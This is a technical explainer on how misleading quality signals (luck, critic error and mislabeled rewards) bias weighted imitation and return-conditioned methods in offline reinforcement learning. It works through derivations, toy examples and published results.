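# Misleading quality signals in weighted imitation: lucky outcomes, critic errors and mislabeled rewards

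## What weighted imitation copies, and what its score is meant to measure

Weighted imitation trains a computer program, the learner, to copy recorded decisions, such as those made by people steering a robot arm, an older control program running a machine, or a language model writing answers. Each example has a score that sets how much it counts in training. Engineers use the method when practice on the real system would be slow, costly or dangerous and they already have recordings of past decisions. Researchers call this setting offline reinforcement learning.

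The score is meant to measure the quality of each decision, but it can rank a worse decision above a better one. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) begins with two people who each buy a lottery ticket. Both choose their favourite numbers, and only one wins the million-dollar prize. Their bets had the same expected reward, so the difference in outcome was luck. If a newcomer kept only the winner's record to learn from, every ticket in her data would be a winning one.

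Her data are accurate. The winner did buy a ticket and collect a million dollars. Her mistake was to judge the decision by the result of one draw.

### The vocabulary

A state, s, is the situation at the moment of decision, such as what a robot's cameras show or the text of an answer so far. An action, a, is what the decision-maker does there. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The recordings come from the behaviour policy, written π0(a|s), which is usually a mixture of several people or programs. For example, *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) treats its data as a mixture of all the policies from earlier rounds of training.

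The return is the total reward that followed an action in one recorded attempt. (Many authors discount later rewards, which changes nothing here.) The action value Q(s,a) is the average return after taking action a in state s, over all the chance events that may follow. V(s) is the average return from state s under the behaviour policy. The advantage A(s,a) is Q(s,a) minus V(s), which is how much better the action is than what the recorded people or programs do there on average.

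If a lottery ticket costs two dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of winning a million dollars, Q is −1 for buying a ticket and 0 for staying at home. If half the people in the records buy a ticket, V is −0.50 and the advantage of buying is −0.50. The winner's return, however, is 999,998 dollars. A copier guided by the advantage would not buy a ticket, while one guided only by the winner's return would.

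### Why plain copying falls short

Behavioural cloning is imitation that weights every example equally. It trains a policy π to make the recorded actions as probable as possible in their states, by minimising the average of −log π(a|s) over the examples. Given enough data, the policy approaches π0, the mixture of all the demonstrators' behaviour, both clumsy and skilled.

Weighting is meant to let a learner imitate the good behaviour in a dataset of mixed quality. *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2023) states that data for cloning should come from one highly skilled expert, but practical datasets rarely do. In *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, Grigsby and Qi (2021) measured how poor examples affect cloning. They trained agents on five simulated control tasks, saved their behaviour at every stage from very poor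 to expert, and mixed it into nine datasets per task. The cleanest dataset held only good and expert behaviour. In the noisiest one that still held expert examples, poor examples outnumbered expert ones by nearly 65 to 1. Plain cloning got sharply worse as the noise grew, and it often failed even on the cleanest dataset. A learner that filtered the actions and sampled promising ones more often during training still reached expert-level policies on the noisy data.

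*Critic Regularized Regression* (Wang, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) reports similar gaps. On a simulated walking task whose data included both failed and successful attempts, cloning scored 417 and a filtered version scored 936.

The evidence for weighting now includes real robots as well as those older simulations. *TOPReward* (2026) scores robot demonstrations using a model's token probabilities as the reward. Cloning weighted by these scores beat plain cloning on all six real-world tasks tested, each with 50 possibly flawed demonstrations. Ten trials per task is a small sample, but improvement on all six tasks is unlikely to be chance. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026) describes another risk of copying an imperfect teacher, here a model that interprets images and text. Cloning the teacher's plausible mistakes can make the learner more confident in them, and so less likely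 to ask for help in similar states.

Weighting does not always help. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) compares cloning all the attempts in a robot dataset with cloning only the best ones. On reaching, sliding and lifting, about 90% of the attempts had good scores. Cloning the best 90% scored 0.899, 0.659 and 0.784 on these tasks, while cloning everything scored 0.924, 0.681 and 0.823. On the hardest task, where only about half the attempts succeeded, cloning the best half scored 0.723 and cloning everything scored 0.818. These differences are within the error margins, so the fair reading is that filtering did not help. Filtering also discarded data when each task had only a few hundred attempts.

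### Three ways to weight

The crudest rule keeps the top k percent of attempts. *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes this as a weight of 1 for every example from an attempt whose return was above a threshold and 0 for the rest, with the threshold set to keep k percent. Because the rule weights whole attempts, it keeps the mistakes in the attempts it selects and discards the good moves in the others.

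A finer rule judges single actions and keeps those with positive advantage. Nobody knows the true advantage, so somebody has to estimate it, and Grigsby and Qi list two main routes. One takes the recorded return and subtracts a learned estimate of V. The other trains a critic, a model that estimates Q, and compares its figure for the recorded action with its average figure for the actions the current policy would take. (The second route measures advantage against the learner's own policy, so the bar can rise during training.)

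The third rule keeps every action but weights it by exp(A/β), where A is the action's advantage. A lower temperature β makes the selection sharper. An action whose advantage is one point higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight when β = 1 and about 22,000 times the weight when β = 0.1. Weights that large can make training fail, so most implementations cap them; Wang and colleagues and *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* both use a cap of 20. Some authors, including Grigsby and Qi, multiply by β instead of dividing, so a large β in their work means sharp selection.

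The exponential weight comes from solving an optimization problem. Peng and colleagues look for the policy with the highest average advantage within a fixed KL divergence of the behaviour policy π0. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The solution is π0(a|s) · exp(A(s,a)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, where β sets how strongly departures from the data are penalized.

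The best rule seems to depend on how much data the learner can do without. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the positive-advantage filter did well on easy tasks, where it removed poor actions more aggressively. On a hard task, making a simulated human body run, it kept only 10 to 12% of the actions and scored 412, while the exponential rule scored 586.

### The average-weight identity

All of these rules obey one formula, and most of what goes wrong with weighted imitation follows from it.

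Take a single state s and suppose the data hold many examples from it. A fraction π0(a|s) of them show action a. Different copies of the same action may carry different weights, because one attempt went well and another badly, so let w̄(s,a) be the average weight over the copies of action a. The weighted learner then picks π to maximise

sum over a of π0(a|s) · w̄(s,a) · log π(a|s),

subject to the chances π(a|s) adding up to one. The individual weights have already dropped out, and only their averages remain. A Lagrange multiplier λ takes care of the constraint: setting the derivative for each action to λ gives π0(a|s) · w̄(s,a) / π(a|s) = λ. So π(a|s) is proportional to π0(a|s) · w̄(s,a), and λ is the sum of those products over all actions:

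π(a|s) = π0(a|s) · w̄(s,a) / [sum over b of π0(b|s) · w̄(s,b)].

The learner converges to the old policy times each action's average weight. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* for the case where the weight is the return and all rewards are positive. The average weight of an action is then Q(s,a), so the new policy is π0(a|s) · Q(s,a)/V(s).

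Suppose a robot arm has to lift a mug, and 1,000 recorded attempts start from the same position. The arm grips the rim in 750 attempts, and 300 of those succeed. It grips the handle in the other 250, and 200 of those succeed. With a reward of 1 for success, Q is 0.4 for the rim and 0.8 for the handle, V is 0.5, and the advantages are −0.1 and +0.3. The table uses these true values.

| Weight | Average weight, rim | Average weight, handle | Learned share, rim | Learned share, handle | Successes per 100 tries |
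|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every example (cloning) | 1 | 1 | 75% | 25% | 50 |
| 1 for a success, 0 for a failure | 0.4 | 0.8 | 60% | 40% | 56 |
| exp(A/β), β = 1 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 67% | 33% | 53 |
| exp(A/β), β = 0.1 | 0.37 | 20.09 | 5% | 95% | 78 |
| 1 if A > 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 100% | 80 |

For the second row, 300 of the 500 successes were rim grips, so a learner that copies only successes grips the rim 60% of the time. It still uses the worse grip more often because that grip was much more common in the original data.

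The formula also shows why people trust the method on old data. If π0(a|s) is zero, the product is zero whatever the weight, so the learner never acquires an action that nobody took. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Generative Trajectory Policies* (2025) also notes that weighting changes only the effective frequency of each recorded action, not the data itself. But a wrong weight still shifts the policy among the recorded actions, as readily as a correct one does.

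Neural network policies only approximate the formula, which assumes that the policy can be chosen independently in each state. A network shares its parameters across states, so improving the fit in one state can worsen it in another. Štrupl and colleagues note that with return weights, this trade-off favours states that are common and have a high value. This is one reason to subtract V from the score. Under exponential weights, the subtraction multiplies every weight in a state by the same factor. This leaves the formula's answer for that state unchanged but stops high-value states from dominating the network's fit. Peng and colleagues found the subtraction crucial in practice.

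### Four parts of a score

Ideally the score would be Q(s,a), or the advantage, which ranks the actions in a state identically. What a learner actually gets is

score = Q(s,a) + luck + critic error + label error.

Not every score contains every part. A realised return with correct rewards contains the action value and luck. A critic's estimate contains no luck of its own, but luck in its training data can become critic error. Label error arises when a person or program marks an attempt wrongly, and it carries over into any return or critic built on those marks. Current methods use all three kinds of score. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* weights by a critic, and *TOPReward* weights by a learned reward label. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), a robot-control method, weights each action by its episode's realised return and explicitly avoids the critic's estimate.

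Luck is the gap between one recorded return and the average return for that action, so it averages to zero over all the copies of the action. Pan and Schölkopf split a return exactly into the average value of the starting state plus, at each step, the advantage of the action taken (skill) and the effect of chance events in the environment (luck). When only the first action is scored, the effects of all later steps also count as luck. If the arm grips the mug badly and the operator rescues it, the bad grip still scores well. A mixture of demonstrators makes this worse, since a grip can look good only because the most skilled operator favours it. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, points out that with such data the state may need to include the whole history of the attempt, which can help identify the operator.

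Luck varies from one copy of an action to the next, so in principle it can be reduced by averaging over many copies. A single rim grip returns 0 or 1, while the expected return is 0.4. The average over three rim grips is typically off by about 0.28, and the average over 750 is off by about 0.02. In practice, states that include a camera image almost never repeat exactly, so many actions have only one copy, and any averaging has to come from the network treating similar states alike.

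Critic error can be the same for every copy of an action, in which case more data does not average it out. Suppose the critic estimates the rim grip's value at 0.9 when the true value is 0.4, and estimates the handle grip's value correctly. The advantages are then +0.025 for the rim and −0.075 for the handle. With β = 0.1, the learner grips the rim 89% of the time and succeeds in 44 of 100 tries, which is worse than plain cloning. Adding another 10,000 rim grips does not correct the error if the critic gives them all the same 0.9. Retraining the critic on the new data might shrink the error, but that would correct the scores themselves.

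Label errors can be random or systematic. An annotator who occasionally presses the wrong button adds noise that varies between copies and behaves much like luck. A program that counts a lift as a success whenever the mug leaves the table, even if it slips a second later, gives the same undeserved credit to every slippery grip.

Even luck cancels out less reliably than the argument about averages suggests. Peng and colleagues derive their weights from an action's average return, but their basic algorithm uses the recorded return instead. (In their main experiments, they blend it with a learned value estimate to reduce noise.) In the identity, the learner averages the weights computed from individual returns, rather than computing one weight from the average return. The two methods give the same result if the weight rises linearly with the return, as in the theorem of Štrupl and colleagues.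 With an exponential weight, averaging the weights favors actions whose returns vary widely.

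## Why weighting by results favours risky actions

Suppose a gamble returns +1 or −1 with equal probability, while doing nothing always returns 0, so both return 0 on average. If each recorded action is weighted by exp(R/β), where R is its return and β = 1, a win gets weight 2.72 and a loss gets 0.37, so the gamble's average weight is 1.54. Doing nothing always gets weight 1. If the records contain both actions equally often, the learner will gamble 61% of the time. More data does not correct this, because 1.54 is the gamble's true average weight.

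The exponential curve causes the bias because it is convex (it bends upwards), so a step up in return adds more weight than an equal step down removes.

### The variance bonus

When an action's returns follow a normal distribution, the average-weight identity gives the exact size of the effect. Let the returns of action a have mean Q(s,a), written m for short, and variance σ². The density of a return r is then proportional to exp(−(r − m)²/(2σ²)). To find the average weight, multiply this density by exp(r/β) and add up over all r. Completing the square in the exponent gives

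−(r − m)²/(2σ²) + r/β = −(r − m − σ²/β)²/(2σ²) + m/β + σ²/(2β²).

The first term on the right is another normal curve of the same width, so it adds up to the same total as before. Only the last two terms are left, and the average weight is

w̄(s,a) = exp(m/β + σ²/(2β²)) = exp([Q(s,a) + σ²/(2β)] / β).

Put this into the identity, and the learned policy is proportional to

π0(a|s) · exp([Q(s,a) + σ²/(2β)] / β).

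So weighting by recorded returns gives the same policy as weighting by the true action values with a bonus of σ²/(2β) added to each, where σ² is the variance of that action's return. Subtracting V(s) from the score does not remove the bonus.

Suppose a safe action always returns 1.0 and a risky one returns 0.8 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5. The risky action's variance is 0.25, so its bonus is 0.125/β. Its effective score is 0.925 at β = 1, below the safe action's 1.0, but rises to 1.05 at β = 0.5 and 2.05 at β = 0.1. A risky action that is worse by d on average scores higher than a safe one once β falls below σ²/(2d), which is 0.625 here. This makes β hard to tune, because lowering it makes the learner select good actions more strongly but also increases the error in favour of risky ones.

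Returns are often not normal, and the effective score is then β · log(average of exp(R/β)). Control theorists call this the entropic risk measure and usually use it for the opposite purpose, to make a controller avoid large losses. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) expands it for a gamble with a mean of zero. In the present notation, the leading term is again the variance divided by 2β, and the remaining terms are small when β is large. *Approximation of risk-averse optimal feedback control* (2025) shows that, as the weighting becomes very sharp, the score approaches the largest possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is.

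The lottery also shows why more data can make things worse. With β = 50,000 dollars, a losing ticket has a weight of almost exactly 1 and a winning one a weight of about 485 million. One ticket in a million wins, so the average weight is about 486. If the records contain a thousand tickets and as many people who stayed at home, there is probably no winner, and the learner buys a ticket about half the time. With a hundred million of each, it learns to buy one 99.8% of the time.

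Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019), in *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*, traced this preference for risk to the weighting itself. They studied relative entropy policy search, an older robot-learning method that fits a new policy to examples weighted by exponentiated returns. They showed that its update matches a step towards a higher entropic score, and that the temperature has to be positive, which makes the method "risk-seeking by construction". They also see a benefit in risk-seeking, which can widen the range of behaviour that a robot tries, whereas a cautious update always narrows it and may stop exploration too early. That benefit depends on the robot trying things and recording what happens, so a learner with a fixed set of recordings gets the preference for risk without the new information.

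### A coin flip against a sure 0.9

Wang and colleagues give a small example with two arms, in which the lost reward is easy to calculate. Arm 1 gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal chance, and arm 2 always gives 0.9. Two thirds of the recorded pulls are of arm 1 and one third are of arm 2. A policy that maximises expected reward would always pull arm 2.

Under exponential weights, the average weight is (1 + exp(1/β))/2 for arm 1 and exp(0.9/β) for arm 2. The identity then puts the share of arm 2 at

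exp(0.9/β) / [exp(0.9/β) + 1 + exp(1/β)].

The last column of the table shows what would happen if each pull had the weight exp(Q/β), where Q is the arm's true average payoff rather than the payoff of that pull.

| β | Effective score of arm 1 (arm 2: 0.90) | Share of arm 2 | Average payoff | Share of arm 2 with true averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (plain cloning) | 0.50 | 33% | 0.63 | 33% |
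| 0.5 | 0.72 | 42% | 0.67 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 38% | 0.65 | 79% |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 27% | 0.61 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 12% | 0.55 | over 99% |

When the weights use each arm's true average payoff, sharper weighting (a lower temperature) always helps. When they use recorded payoffs, it helps a little and then hurts. The best temperature is about 0.46, and even there arm 2, the better arm, gets only 42% of the pulls, so Wang and colleagues are right that the learner favours arm 1 at every temperature. Below about 0.145, the effective score of arm 1's coin flip exceeds arm 2's score of 0.9, and the learner does worse than if it had given every recorded pull equal weight.

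Arm 1 is preferred partly because it has twice as many examples. If the arms appeared equally often in the records, arm 2 would get the majority at every temperature above 0.145 and lose it below that.

Weights that rise linearly with the payoff do better here than every exponential setting. An average copy of arm 1 then gets a weight of 0.5 and an average copy of arm 2 gets 0.9, which gives arm 2 a share of 47% and an average payoff of 0.69. Luck cancels out because a win adds exactly as much weight as a loss takes away. The drawback is that selection is weak and depends on where zero lies. Adding 10 to every payoff raises the average weights to 10.5 and 10.9, so the share of arm 2 drops to 34%, hardly different from cloning.

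The difference grows if engineers repeat the process, collecting fresh data with the newest policy each time. With proportional weights, the odds of arm 2 grow 1.8-fold each round, so its share is 62% after two rounds. With exponential weights at β = 0.1, the odds fall by about a quarter each round, so its share is 21% after two rounds and keeps shrinking towards zero.

The effect of filtering on recorded payoff depends on the threshold. The average payoff in the data is 0.63, so a filter that keeps every pull above average discards only the losing coin flips. This leaves equal numbers of pulls from both arms, and the learner picks each arm half the time. Wang and colleagues report this outcome for the copied policy in an earlier method, advantage-weighted behavior models. A filter that keeps the top third of payoffs does much worse. Only winning coin flips pay 1, and they make up exactly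 a third of the data, so the learner never pulls arm 2.

The usual cap of 20 on the weights also changes these results. With β = 0.05 and the average payoff subtracted, winning flips and sure payoffs both hit the cap, while losing flips get almost no weight. Each arm again gets a 50% share, whereas arm 2 gets 12% without the cap. At β = 0.1, the cap raises arm 2's share from 27% to 42%. Luck may therefore distort an implementation with capped weights less than the formula suggests, though that is not why the cap was introduced.

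### The gambler who always wins in the records

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, constructed a similar failure case for a related family of methods, which learn to predict the action that goes with a desired result. The best known is Decision Transformer. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it trains a sequence model to predict the next action from the states, the actions and the total reward still to come. At test time, an operator sets a target return, the model produces an action, and the operator subtracts each reward received from that target. The procedure never estimates an action's average value.

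Asking for a return of 1 is equivalent to copying only the attempts that returned 1, which gives those attempts a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0.

Paster and colleagues use an environment with three actions. A random policy collects the data, so each action makes up a third of it. One action always gives a reward of 1. The other two are gambles with negative average rewards. One gamble gives exactly 1 half the time and averages −2.5, so its rewards the other half of the time must average −6. The other gamble never gives exactly 1.

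A dataset has 300 recorded attempts, 100 per action. The attempts that returned 1 are all 100 of the sure action and 50 of the gamble, so a learner that copies them gambles a third of the time. Because the gamble returns −2.5 on average, the learner's average return is 1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 = −0.17. It loses money on average, even though the operator asked for 1 and the sure action guarantees it. With 300 million attempts, the proportions would stay the same and the learner would still average −0.17.

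This failure comes from the filter and does not depend on the exponential curve. The filter removes the gamble's losses, which are six times as large as its wins, and leaves records in which gambling always wins. No policy could produce such records in the real environment. Russo attributes failures of this kind to a mismatch between the definition of success and the objective. Copying successes has a guarantee when the objective is itself the chance of success. *Generative Actor Critic* (2025) likewise uses probability to distinguish finding the behaviour with the highest expected return from finding the behaviour that is likely, given that the return was high.

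Paster and colleagues also prove when a copied policy will hit its target reliably. Suppose an observer knows the history of an attempt so far and then learns that the attempt eventually reached the target. If that news changes the odds of what the environment does next, the target is not reliably achievable by copying. In the gambling world the news changes the odds completely, since it rules out a loss. (The proof needs a policy that remembers the whole history. The three researchers corrected an earlier version that did not require this.)

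Their experimental results matched the calculation. Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 on the gambling task at its best target return, while the sure action gives 1.0. Conservative Q-Learning, which learns action values and pushes down the values of actions missing from the data, scored 1.0. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, Decision Transformer won about 57% of games and Conservative Q-Learning won 70%. Training on all 5 million frames instead of 5% of them did not improve the return-conditioned learner.

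The third test was Connect Four against an opponent that leaves the rightmost column unblocked 20% of the time. Half the data came from a near-perfect player and half from one that only ever dropped pieces in that column and hoped. The figures for this test need care. Paster and colleagues' table of results gives Decision Transformer 0.8 out of 1, while their text says that the return-conditioned learner could not get above 0.2, which is nearer to the 0.24 they list for a simpler network. On the first figure it beat Conservative Q-Learning, at 0.61, and on the others it did far worse. The gambling result has a calculation behind it and is much safer to rely on. (ESPER, the remedy they propose, replaces each attempt's return with an average over similar attempts.)

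### Why the standard benchmarks hid this

Decision Transformer looked strong when it appeared in 2021. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that it averaged 74.7 on the simulated walking and running tasks of D4RL, a standard offline benchmark, compared with 54.2 for Conservative Q-Learning and 47.7 for plain cloning. On the Atari game Breakout, it scored 267.5, compared with 211.1 for Conservative Q-Learning.

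These tasks involve almost no chance. Paster and colleagues point out that in a deterministic environment, a sequence of actions that reached a goal once will reach it again if replayed. A high return is then good evidence about the actions that led to it. The demonstrator's behaviour can still vary, so an attempt may include an early mistake and a later recovery, but a learner that copies the whole attempt also copies the recovery. The environment contributes almost nothing to σ², and so almost nothing to the variance bonus.

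Many practical tasks are unpredictable because they involve other people, as driving and conversation do. Hidden information has the same effect as chance, because the learner cannot tell whether a good result came from the action or from something it could not see. A method can therefore top a deterministic leaderboard and still fail on such tasks.

### Tests with real randomness

Helson, Alizadeh and Giovanidis (2026), in *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control*, observe that earlier comparisons either left chance out or added it only after training on deterministic data. Adding it after training misses the problem, because the data contain no lucky returns to copy. Helson et al. instead trained on data that included chance, from a simulated mobile phone network with three base stations and five moving users. The learner adjusts the signal strength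 at which each station accepts a user. The dataset had 500 attempts by an expert policy and 500 by a medium one, and a score of 100 means expert performance.

An experiment compared three methods: Decision Transformer, a variant of it that adds a critic's estimate of expected return, and Conservative Q-Learning. When users barely moved, the three scored between 94.6 and 95.6. When users moved widely, the medium policy sometimes beat the expert by chance, and the scores fell to 81.5, 83.0 and 84.8. The differences among these last three scores mean little, because each score averages only 30 attempts and has a standard error of about 9 points.

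The second source of chance was radio fading, which randomly changes the reward but not the recorded state. Under fading, Decision Transformer scored 47.7, the variant with a critic 80.4 and Conservative Q-Learning 94.0. The 46-point gap between first and last is well outside the noise, with standard errors of about 12 points each. This is expected, because fading changes the return regardless of which action was better, and a learner that copies actions according to their return treats that change as evidence about the action.

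Removing half of the expert attempts lowered Decision Transformer's score from 81.5 to 59.9, but Conservative Q-Learning's only from 84.8 to 81.4. Removing half of the medium attempts as well raised Decision Transformer's score to 73.2, even though it left less data. Helson and colleagues suggest that when expert attempts are scarce, lucky medium ones make up more of the high returns and the model copies them. The scores are too uncertain to be sure of this partial recovery, but the explanation fits the identity, which multiplies each action's weight by how common it is.

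They also tested the methods on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, with and without random wind. Wind lowered Decision Transformer's score by 6.9 points and the critic-guided variant's by 0.1. It also lowered Conservative Q-Learning's score by 4.3 points. That method does not copy actions based on their return, so lucky returns can't explain all of the damage that wind does.

Another test comes from *OGBench* (2024), a benchmark in which a learner must reach chosen goals using only recorded movements. One of its mazes has black holes that carry the agent at random to one of three exits, one of which is a dead end. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) describes the design as penalising "lucky" optimism. On the version where a moving point must combine short recorded trips into longer ones, the best of the six methods in *OGBench*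 reached the goal 44% of the time. Another method reached half the goals in the giant maze, which has no teleporters, but only 9% in the teleport maze. The other five methods reached none in the giant maze.

Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call the underlying failure a "path mirage". A few recorded trips through a black hole happen to end near the goal, and the learner treats the hole as a reliable shortcut. The affected methods learn values, so luck can also enter a critic this way. Many of them use an expectile loss, which penalises underestimates more than overestimates. If underestimates have weight κ and overestimates have weight 1 − κ, the estimate for a coin flip between 0 and 1 settles at κ. With κ = 0.9, the coin flip in Wang and colleagues' example gets the same value as the sure 0.9. The asymmetric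 loss is meant to pick out the best recorded choices, but when the learner fits it to pairs of successive states without the action between them, it cannot distinguish a good choice from a lucky outcome.

Bae and colleagues' planner identifies points where recorded attempts split into very different futures, and scores each route by all the branches that follow. They report its largest gains on long tasks with a lot of randomness. However, the scoring rule overcorrects, because a single recorded branch that ends where the goal is out of reach gives a route an infinite penalty. The planner then drops that route, even if the bad branch occurred once in a million attempts.

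## When copying successes is safe, and when it is not

Many AI developers train on successes alone. They have a language model attempt a problem many times and train it further on the correct answers, or they run a robot and keep the attempts that a success detector approves. Despite the gambling examples, this method has a guarantee, which Russo proved in 2026. If the success label matches what the developers want, and the learner copies the successful actions exactly, its success rate cannot be lower than that of the recorded behaviour.

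### Why exact copying cannot lower the success rate

In Russo's setting every attempt ends in success or failure. Q(s,a) is then an action's chance of success, and the average-weight identity gives the learned policy, which Russo writes as π+:

π+(a|s) = π0(a|s) · Q(s,a)/V(s) = π0(a|s) · (1 + A(s,a)/V(s)).

If an action succeeds 20% more often than average, the learner copies it 20% more often. In the mug example, the rim grip succeeds 20% less often than average and the handle grip succeeds 60% more often.

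Russo defines "action-influence" as the average of (A/V)² over the recorded actions. It measures how much the choice of action affects the chance of success. For the mug it is 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.12.

The action-influence measures both how far the policy moves and how much it improves. The chi-squared divergence between a new policy π and the old policy π0 is the average of (π/π0 − 1)² over the recorded actions, and for π+ the term π/π0 − 1 equals A/V. The average advantage under π+ is the sum over actions of π0 · (1 + A/V) · A. Advantages average to zero under the old policy, so this sum reduces to the average of A², divided by V. Dividing by V again gives the relative gain, which equals the action-influence. The mug learner's success rate rises from 50% to 56%, a relative gain of 12%.

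An average of squares cannot be negative, so neither can the gain. The argument extends to attempts with many decisions. Suppose the learner uses π+ for the first decision and the old behaviour afterwards. From every state, its chance of success is at least as high as before. The same holds if it uses π+ for two decisions, then three, and so on to the end of the attempt. (Russo's statement prints the overall result as a strict improvement, but his proof gives "at least as high". If all actions succeed equally often, nothing changes.)

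Russo also shows that π+ has the highest average advantage, measured at the states the old policy visits, among all policies whose chi-squared change is no larger than the action-influence. With several states, this limit applies to the total change, with each state weighted by how often successful attempts pass through it. In the mug example, a limit of 0.12 lets the handle's share rise to at most 40%. The data determine the limit, whereas with exponential weights an engineer has to choose β.

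The chi-squared limit tightly restricts how much the share of a rare action can grow. If an action makes up one in 10,000 of the records, a chi-squared limit of 1 lets its share grow to about 1%, while a KL limit of 1, the kind that produces exponential weights, lets it grow to about 15%. Dropping a common action uses little of the chi-squared limit, so the learner can still concentrate on one action that appears often in the records.

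Because of this caution, the learner may hardly improve. In Russo's example, two arms succeed with chances 0.495 and 0.505 and appear equally often in the records. A learner that copies the successes pulls the better arm 50.5% of the time, which raises its success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always pulling the better arm would raise it to 0.505, so copying successes closes only 1% of the gap. The action-influence is 0.0001, which equals the relative gain in success rate.

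Repeating the process with fresh attempts helps, but slowly. Each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better arm by 0.505/0.495, so reaching a 99% share takes about 230 rounds. Russo shows that if engineers take only one small training step before collecting new attempts, the step points in the same direction as REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that increases the success rate directly.

### Why earlier studies reported failures

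Part of the disagreement is about what to compare the learner with. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, compared it with the best possible policy, while Russo compares it with the recorded behaviour. In one of the 2022 paper's examples, one arm succeeds 99% of the time and appears in 1% of the records, and the other succeeds 1% of the time and appears in the remaining 99%. (The paper uses a general ε in place of 1%.) Successes then come equally from both arms, so the learner pulls each half the time and succeeds 50% of the time. That is 49 points below the best policy, but about 25 times the success rate of the recorded behaviour, which was just under 2%.

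The more serious failures, including the gambling example that Paster and colleagues constructed, happen when the definition of success doesn't match the objective. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) describes one action that gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.01, for an average of 1, and another that always gives 10. A learner told to aim for the highest recorded reward copies only the attempts that received 100, so it always takes the risky action. Russo's guarantee still holds in such cases, but it only ensures that the learner becomes more likely to receive exactly the chosen reward, and its average reward can fall.

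### Turning a graded return into a success label

Most tasks have graded returns, so someone has to decide what counts as a success. Russo's method scales the returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labels each attempt a success with probability equal to its scaled return. An attempt with a scaled return of 0.7 has a 70% chance of counting as a success. A policy's chance of success then equals its average scaled return, so the guarantee also applies to the average return.

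The proof uses a random draw, but weighting each attempt by its scaled return gives the same policy on average with less noise. This is the linear weighting that Štrupl and colleagues studied, so it also favors better attempts only weakly when all the scaled returns are far above zero.

Engineers usually set a return threshold instead. Russo treats the threshold as a proxy for the faithful label and derives what it does to the true objective. At any state,

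(true gain with the proxy) / (true gain with the faithful label) = (contrast under the proxy / contrast under the faithful label) × correlation.

The contrast is the standard deviation of the actions' success rates divided by their mean, which equals the square root of the action-influence. The correlation is between the actions' advantages under the proxy and their true advantages. A proxy therefore helps if it separates the actions more sharply and still ranks them roughly correctly. If the correlation is negative, sharper separation makes the damage worse.

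Yang and colleagues' two actions show both effects. The table assumes that the records contain each action equally often.

| What the learner copies | Contrast | Correlation | Share of the sure 10 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | – | – | 50% | 5.5 |
| Faithful label | 0.82 | +1 | 91% | 9.2 |
| Payoffs above 5 | 0.98 | +1 | 99% | 9.9 |
| Payoffs above 50 | 1.00 | −1 | 0% | 1.0 |

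The threshold of 5 does better than the faithful label because the sure action always passes it and the long shot almost never does. The threshold of 50 has slightly more contrast but the wrong sign. With two actions, the correlation can only be +1 or −1, so it switches abruptly from one to the other.

Russo's larger example has 100 arms, and the learner's performance changes gradually as the threshold rises. One special arm reliably pays about 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, but their payoffs cluster near 0 and near 1, and some are more volatile than others. Each arm appears equally often in the records. At moderately high thresholds, the learner improves much more than it does with the faithful label, because the special arm nearly always passes and the others mostly fail. When the threshold is too high for the special arm's steady 0.9 to pass, the volatile arms still sometimes do, and the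 improvement turns negative.

The following figures are calculated from the payoff distributions that Russo specifies. Plain cloning averages 0.504. The faithful label raises the special arm's share from 1% to 1.8% and the average to 0.507. A threshold of 0.85 raises the share to about 3% and the average to 0.512, a gain over plain cloning roughly 2.6 times that of the faithful label. With thresholds above about 0.97, the special arm's share falls below 1%, and at 0.99 it is about 0.2%.

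The harm in this example is small because the volatile arms are no worse than the other ordinary ones, so at worst the learner never pulls the special arm and averages 0.5. When the volatile option is much worse than the alternatives, as in the table, the same mistake loses most of the payoff. The engineer also cannot see the turning point in the filtered data, because every attempt there has a high return on either side of it.

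### What it takes to find the best policy

Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out when return-conditioned methods such as Decision Transformer come close to the best policy. Their theorem concerns attempts of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It assumes that at least a fraction α of the recorded attempts from each starting state reached the target, and that the learner subtracts each reward it receives from the target. It also assumes that the environment is nearly deterministic: at each step, the reward and next state differ from their usual values with a chance of at most ε. The learner's average return then falls short of the target by at most

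ε · (1/α + 2) · H².

If ε is zero, the learner reaches its target exactly, and it is optimal if that target is the best achievable return. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the environment becomes more random. With 10 steps, a tenth of the attempts reaching the target and a 1% chance of a surprise at each step, the formula allows a shortfall of 12, which is more than the maximum return of 10. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 1, the chance of a surprise at each step would have to be below one in 1,200. A later analysis, *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025), reaches a compatible conclusion, proving that several related methods behave near-optimally when the environment is close enough to deterministic.

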